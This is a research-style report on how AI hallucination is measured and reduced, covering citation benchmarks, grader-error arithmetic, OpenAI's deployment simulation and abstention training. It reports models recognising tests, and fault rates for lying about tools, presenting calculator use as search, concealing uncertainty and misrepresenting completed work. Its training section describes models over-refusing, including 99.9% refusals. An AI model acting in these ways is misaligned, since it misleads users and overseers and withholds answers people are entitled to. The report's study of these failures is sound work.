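OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar procedure for LongFact and FActScore questions. The o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, then checks them in batches of ten using a web browser and labels each one true, false or unsure. The error rate can depend on how unsure claims are counted. If a grader labels 90 claims true, 2 false and 8 unsure, the error rate is 2% when unsure claims count as correct and 10% when they count as errors.

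LongFact has become easy for strong models. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate, the share of claims that are wrong, can be as low as around 1% even without search. They attribute low rates on such tests to the topics, which the web usually covers extensively.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the papers used for the research questions had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. After each reply, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

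The grader extracts claims that come with a citation, then searches for each source and opens web pages and PDFs. It searches up to five times, stopping once it has enough evidence, and selects roughly 1,500 words of relevant text. It then checks whether the cited source exists and has the right details, and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail.

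Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader looks for packages, functions and settings that don't exist. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one.

The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models of early 2026, first without web search and then with it.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
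|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages considerably. The rate was higher with search in only two cases, GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Each figure comes from at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine a share of claims in three domains with a share of whole responses in the fourth.

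Search was much better at preventing faulty references than at ensuring that the cited sources supported the claims. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, so they often cited papers whose details they couldn't check. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

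In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, the rate fell because conversations moved from broad requests, such as building an application, to narrow ones, such as fixing a function.

More reasoning didn't reliably lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, and fell again to 25.7% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting, although the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer answers with more references contain more claims that could be wrong.

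GPT-5-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard without search, compared with about 1% for its model family on LongFact. HalluHard's questions are harder, but the tests also count different things. HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, while LongFact counts it as correct. The HalluHard rate is therefore a good guide to whether a lawyer can rely on a footnote, but it is a poor measure of how often the model's statements are false.

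In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared questions about invented artworks and papers with questions about obscure real ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real ones. The training text may contain just enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess.

### Whether models still invent references

Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist. Gubailovsky (2026) describes the study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, written for the Russian magazine TechInsider. The researchers chose 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the prompts from those papers to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the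 behaviours had practically disappeared in newer models, after about 16 months on average.

This is good evidence of progress on the prompts that used to produce invented references. It doesn't show that the references support the claims attached to them, which was the more common failure on HalluHard. The old prompts are also public, so developers may have trained models on them.

Slightly older models still invented legal cases. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers at Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. At that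 rate, a brief with fifteen citations would average about one hallucination. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

Instructing a system to cite sources may cause some of these errors. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and checked the references automatically. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when the citation requirements were stricter. Without such requirements, they more often made unsupported claims about concepts. A developer who stops requiring citations may therefore only make errors harder to find, although 36 documents are too few to give reliable rates.

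### Answers that must follow supplied documents

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, which measures whether a long answer uses only information from a document in the prompt. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 English words. Google published 860 examples and kept 859 private.

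In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), human raters wrote requests to summarise documents, rewrite them or answer questions. They avoided tasks that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, so that a model's failures would mostly come from how it used the document.

Three model graders assess each answer in two phases. They first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with a vague sentence or two. They then check whether the source document supports the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard with 83.6%. The test measures only faithfulness to the document, so an answer that accurately repeats the document's mistakes passes.

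The original graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Version 2 of the test uses the same prompts with newer graders, so a model's score can change between versions even if its answers don't. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google made the wider set of FACTS tests and that a Google model came first. The private examples and graders from several companies reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

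Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims can also be too forgiving for professional work. A report on a company takeover that gets 99 contract clauses right and invents one that would block the sale would score 99%, but the client wouldn't find it acceptable. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for any task with a material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. It records minor errors but doesn't penalise them.

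The test has 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. In a typical task, the model reads a company's contracts and writes a report on what happens to them if the company changes owner. Three AI models then grade the report against a list of criteria. The score is the share of graders that find the report meets every criterion, or zero if the report contains a material hallucination.

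These are five of the leading results as of early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max effort (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

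Of these five, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria, but it made about 200 material errors over the 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law. Astra for Law still scored low, mostly because its reports usually missed at least one criterion rather than because of hallucinations. A model therefore can't succeed by leaving out every doubtful point, since an omission can lower its score as much as an invented claim.

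### Errors made by the grader

Model graders make mistakes too, and these matter most when the model being tested makes very few. Let sensitivity be the share of wrong claims that the grader flags, and let the false-alarm rate be the share of right claims that it flags. Then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The observed error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

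| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged claims that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 4% |

The same grader would be adequate for models with error rates of 30% or 60%, but bad at measuring progress between good models. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%.

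A tester who knows the grader's two rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the tester assumed 4%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and if they assumed 6%, it would be below zero.

A very low observed error rate rules out a high false-alarm rate. A grader that finds errors in 1% of claims can't be wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. But it may still miss errors. If it catches half of them and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2%.

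Developers often report only how often the grader agrees with people. OpenAI had people independently check claims from the grader it used on real ChatGPT conversations, and the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. So some of the 25% was human error, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

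A grader's rate of agreement with human raters isn't enough to correct a result, because it counts missed errors and false alarms together. If 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that accepts every claim will miss every error but still agree with perfect human raters 95% of the time.

Agreement with human annotators limits how far the grader's overall failure rate can be from theirs. On HalluHard, the grader agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about content, so the share of those claims it marked as failures could differ from theirs by at most 12.1 points. Claude Opus 4.5's content failures on research questions fell by 54 points with search, and grading errors of that size are far too small to explain the drop. The grader did better than SAFE, which agreed with the annotators on 81.8%, but the comparison used only about 120 claims, so the difference is about seven claims.

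Some model graders perform poorly even with an answer key. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus asked models for his own biography and marked their mistakes. He then gave five model graders a list of the known false facts and asked them to find those facts in the biographies. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of them, and only 25% of the passages it flagged were errors. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, and 99% of its flags were right, even though its own biography of Monperrus contained four errors. The test covers only one person's biography, and most graders have no such list.

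A grader can also be accurate on some material and poor on the rest. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check whether references are real. All the models raised far more false alarms on papers from 2024 and 2025 than on papers from 2021 to 2023. They also caught more invented references among the newer papers, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Using a false-alarm rate measured on older papers to correct results for newer ones would therefore make the correction badly wrong.

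Technical failures and variation between runs can also distort results. One HALLMARK run with DeepSeek-R1 lost 151 of 448 entries to connection errors, including all 148 invented references, so its detection rate reflected only the connection errors. When the researchers tested two Anthropic models in May and again in September 2026 with identical settings, the models swapped ranks, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points each time.

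The best way to find a grader's two rates is to have experts check a sample of its decisions, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In the example with a 1% true rate, the grader would flag 585 of 10,000 claims, and 90 of those would be actual errors. Experts could check all 585 and remove the false alarms. The ten errors the grader missed would be among the 9,415 claims it accepted, so a random check of 100 of those would probably find none. Even a check of that size can take hours. HalluHard's annotators needed about ten hours for about 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first. A tester can also insert known errors into answers and count how many the grader catches, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

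## Testing on real conversations, and how far results can be trusted

A developer can't use SimpleQA to find out how often its chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. The test's questions are deliberately hard, the answers are a few words long, and the model can't search the web, whereas ChatGPT does so by default. Developers have therefore started to test new models on de-identified conversations, which are real conversations between users and older models with names and other personal details removed.

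Another reason is that models can recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled about 99% or more of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. None of those tests measured hallucination, but a SimpleQA question looks at least as much like an exam. If a model guesses less when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its reliability in ordinary use.

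### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT questions

For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI ran its new models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and marked errors as minor or major. The table shows OpenAI's results. gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

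| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model made fewer errors just by saying less. With 4.5% of its claims wrong and 7.2 correct claims per answer, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3. It gave about 6% fewer correct claims than o3 and 70% fewer wrong ones, which is a real improvement. The trade-off was less favourable for gpt-5-main, which gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and about 38% fewer wrong ones.

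gpt-5-thinking has almost the same error rate per claim as per answer, even though each answer contains seven or eight claims. If errors were spread at random, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8% of answers, or about one in 21, contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

The measured improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking depends heavily on the questions, so a developer could truthfully advertise a small improvement or a large one. On SimpleQA without web access, the share of questions answered wrongly fell only from 46% to 40%. On the ChatGPT prompts, the share of wrong claims fell by almost two thirds. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3.

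OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations behind the ChatGPT figures. Grader error also matters more at 4.5% than at 12.7%.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's more recent system cards use a harder set of conversations. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It had the new model answer in the same conversations and measured two things:

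- the share of answers with any factual error, which OpenAI calls the response-level hallucination rate
- the share of answers that repeat the particular error the user flagged

The two measures work best together, because a model can avoid the flagged error and still be wrong, for example by replacing one wrong date with another.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors overall than Sol and also repeated flagged ones significantly less often. According to OpenAI, Astra's advantage was especially large at settings where the model answers very quickly with little reasoning.

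Flagged conversations make efficient test material because a set of past failures should contain far more major errors than ordinary answers do. If 5% of ordinary answers contain a major error, a grader has to check about 1,000 to find 50. Because the test set is selected for failures, the results don't show how often users encounter errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set should be much higher than in ordinary public use.

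The set also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A user who believed that PGGB stood for "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" would have had no reason to flag the answer. A model could therefore score better on the flagged set while making as many of the errors that users don't notice.

Building a test from past failures can even distort a comparison between two models. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, but only 40 of those questions are the same. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would get all 100 wrong and the new one 40, though they are equally accurate on the full set. In practice, the old model would probably get some right on a second attempt, which would narrow the gap. How much this favours Astra over Sol depends on which earlier models the flags came from.

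The hallucination sections of both 2026 cards only include tests on flagged conversations, so they don't show whether the 2025 figure of 4.5% wrong claims has since gone up or down.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate everyday rates before release. The method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

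1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use model graders to count the replies with each known fault, and search the replies for new kinds of fault.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the forecast with the actual rate.

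The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover errors about uploaded documents. They also replayed only one reply per conversation.

Williams and colleagues measure how far off each forecast was with a ratio:

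error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. The median error was 1.5, so if a fault actually occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Half the forecasts were worse than that, and OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as large.

The researchers forecast 20 kinds of fault for GPT-5.4, most of them unrelated to factual accuracy. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four that involve misleading the user. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

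| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fabricated facts, the category closest to hallucination, was one of those the simulation forecast badly. It predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would be less than half of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was a fifth higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the simulation. Williams and colleagues disclose that they originally recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 and later corrected it to 267.7. The error had made the simulation look better by comparison.

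The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 faults, and the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that the simulation would do better overall. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, doing better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate.

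The simulation also did much better than tests built from past failures. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on disallowed content, such as hate speech, over three model releases. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The tests built from past failures were right in 7 of 13, about as good as a coin toss. OpenAI's flagged hallucination set might do better, but OpenAI selects its conversations in a similar way.

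Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the replay and the real product. Web search is hard to replay, for example, because a search today doesn't return the same pages as it did when the user asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. OpenAI can probably fix some of these differences with better engineering.

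OpenAI had changed the method by the time it released GPT-5.6. To check the new method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real conversations. The median error was still 1.5 for the group of faults that includes fabricated facts. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. In these simulations, Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often.

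OpenAI used a lenient standard for calling these changes significant. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each fault and did not adjust for testing many faults at once. With 20 faults and no real changes, about two would appear significant by chance. The 10% fall in concealed uncertainty could easily be one of these chance results.

OpenAI plays down an apparent increase in fabricated facts because the overall rate is very low and the grader for this category has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are wrong. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it would apply equally to a decrease. At 322 flags per 100,000 replies, more than half the flags would be wrong if the grader wrongly flagged only 2 replies in 1,000.

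GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, 322 in 100,000, is about 0.3%, far below the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers that contained a major error. The two figures probably measure different things. The grader for fabricated facts also reads the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI classes fabrication as misbehaviour, along with lying about tools, so the 0.3% may leave out many honest mistakes. GPT-5.4's actual hallucination rate is probably much higher.

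Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private ones. When Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to rank two similar models.

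### A published rate that changed twice

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement. At 2:23 p.m. Eastern time, the announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 5:20 p.m., the rates were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, the announcement had returned to the original figures.

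Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol by the first pair of figures, and about a fifth as often by the second.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Variation of that size hardly matters for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

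Random variation is also unlikely to explain these changes, because both models' rates fell together by two or three points and then returned to exactly their original values. It seems more likely that OpenAI switched to results from a different test set-up and then switched back.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gives almost no details about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the 4.2% figure is. If the test had 500 items, 4.2% would mean 21 errors, and the true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be from about 2.7% to 6.3%. With 5,000 items, the range would be about 3.7% to 4.8%.

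The 4.2% probably comes from the flagged conversations, since the card's hallucination section describes no other test. If so, Astra's rate in everyday use should be lower. But the announcement reports the best scores at any level of reasoning effort, so someone using a faster setting may get more errors.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark work at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model and the test set-up in the days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. A developer that reports a hallucination rate should at least publish the number of items, the source of the questions and the model's settings.

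### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a tester checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

If a model's error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

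p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what it means for a product that gives a million answers.

| Answers checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

These limits assume that the grader catches every error. If it catches only half of them, the limits double. The tested questions must also be a random sample of what users ask, so a perfect score on geography questions gives no limit for questions about drug doses.

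Comparing two good models takes even more data. If one model errs once in 1,000 answers and another once in 2,000, a tester would need about 47,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can grade that many answers with a model, but not with experts who need several minutes per claim.

Deployment simulation can miss rare failures, even with very large samples. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore still relies on tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures. Those tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

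### Asking the same question again

The rule of three also requires independent answers. If a tester asks 100 questions 30 times each and the model tends to repeat its answers, 3,000 correct answers show little more about new questions than 100 would, so the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

Repeating questions can show whether a model answers each one consistently. A model that gets 90% right on every run might fail the same tenth of the questions each time or a different tenth. Its average score would be equally steady either way, so the closely matching scores from repeated runs of AA-Omniscience don't show whether individual answers were consistent.

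*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Google released the test in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

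The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%. On this stricter test, the weakest of the 12 models in their main comparison scored only 18.6%, even though all 12 could solve at least 98.5% of the families of prompt variants when one success in several attempts was enough.

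For the best models, much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, all four will be right only 89% of the time. A user who asks one question still has a 97% chance of a correct answer. The stricter score matters more to a company that runs the same task thousands of times without anyone checking the output.

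OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads the test with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). With 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, so small differences in rank mean little. Rojas adds that scores change with how much computing each model uses per answer.

These error rates don't apply to everyday questions either. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test is much better evidence of how reliably models read pictures than of how often they invent facts.

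Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeated questions over a longer period and on subjects closer to ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, the staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were about simple facts, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

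The staff judged whether answers were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent over time and in different wordings, and balanced on democratic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

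If the staff asked all five models all 22 questions every day, they would have collected 7,700 answers. That is plenty to check whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day, but 22 questions are far too few to estimate how often it is wrong about British public life.

Full Fact's findings also help show which errors a developer could catch automatically. If a model is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, comparing its answers to the same question may expose the error, as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. But if it gives the same outdated rule every day, the answers will match, so the developer will need a current source to find the mistake.

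## Training a model to decline when it is unsure

Developers can also produce training data by asking a model each question many times. If they have the correct answers, they can find out which questions the model reliably gets right, then train it to answer those and decline the rest.

### Finding out what the model knows

In *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question. They labelled a question known if at least seven answers were right, and unknown if none was. They left out the questions in between, where a right answer might have been luck.

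*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers per question and labelled a question unknown only if every answer was wrong. The same rule with ten samples can give a different label. If a model has a 1% chance of being right on each try, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 tries right, so the question would probably not count as unknown. With ten tries, it has about a 90% chance of getting none right, so the question probably would.

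Developers publish little about how they do this for their own products. Meta gave an outline in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
3. Have Llama 3 grade the answers for correctness, using the passage as the reference, and for how informative they are.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as training data.

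This method needs no human-written answers, but it only covers facts that appear in the pretraining text. To decline questions about topics missing from that text, possibly including PGGB, the model has to generalise from facts it was trained on but didn't retain.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the second step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The model answers each training question once. In the training data, the researchers add "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They then fine-tune the model on these examples. In a variant, they replace the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

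Zhang and colleagues used a score called average precision to measure whether a model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model hardly improved (25.0 against 24.2). On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning helped LLaMA-13B with subjects not in its training data but made LLaMA-7B slightly worse.

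Later researchers have mostly used a blunter version, in which the model learns to reply "I don't know" to every question whose answer it doesn't know. This can make the model decline far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a model this way on general factual questions and then gave it school maths problems. It declined 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before the training to 2.4%. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 82% to 10%. The models had probably learned to refuse questions that looked unfamiliar, including ones they could answer.

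Changing the share of refusals in the training data gives the developer little control over how often the model refuses. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, raising that share from 10% to 30% left the refusal rate between about 11% and 13%.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstained

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, and a grader gives each reply a reward. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

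Suppose a model is asked the same question eight times. It answers correctly twice, answers incorrectly four times, and abstains twice. The table compares two sets of rewards.

| Reply | Number | Reward (1 or 0) | Against the mean of 0.25 | Reward (1, 0 or −1) | Against the mean of −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

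If right answers earn a reward of 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, the training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. Giving abstentions a reward between those for right and wrong answers encourages abstentions and discourages wrong answers, while still favouring right answers most.

If C of the G replies are right and W are wrong, the mean of the three-way rewards is (C − W)/G, so an abstention scores (W − C)/G above the mean. The training therefore encourages abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, a correctness threshold of 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes adjusting the penalty for wrong answers to the subject, for example 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 raises the threshold to 99%.

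Wei, Yang and colleagues, some of them at Meta, tested three-way rewards on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, which the model answered without access to documents. Their two-way reward also treated wrong answers and abstentions alike, but gave both −1 instead of 0.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
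| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning ("I don't know" version) | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two-way rewards | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way rewards | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Training with three-way rewards cut the rate of wrong answers by 28 percentage points and the rate of right answers by about one point. Two-way rewards raised accuracy by almost three points, but the model stopped abstaining, so it gave more wrong answers than it had before training.

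The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the model documents to read. If abstaining earns a reward of r, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 moves this threshold from 50% to 75%. In the experiment, that increase made the model abstain on 9.7 more questions per hundred, so it gave 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones. About 63% of the answers it no longer gave were right, which is between the two thresholds, as the theory predicts.

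*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But this control can fail abruptly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a model to refuse 99.9% of questions.

### When the model stops answering

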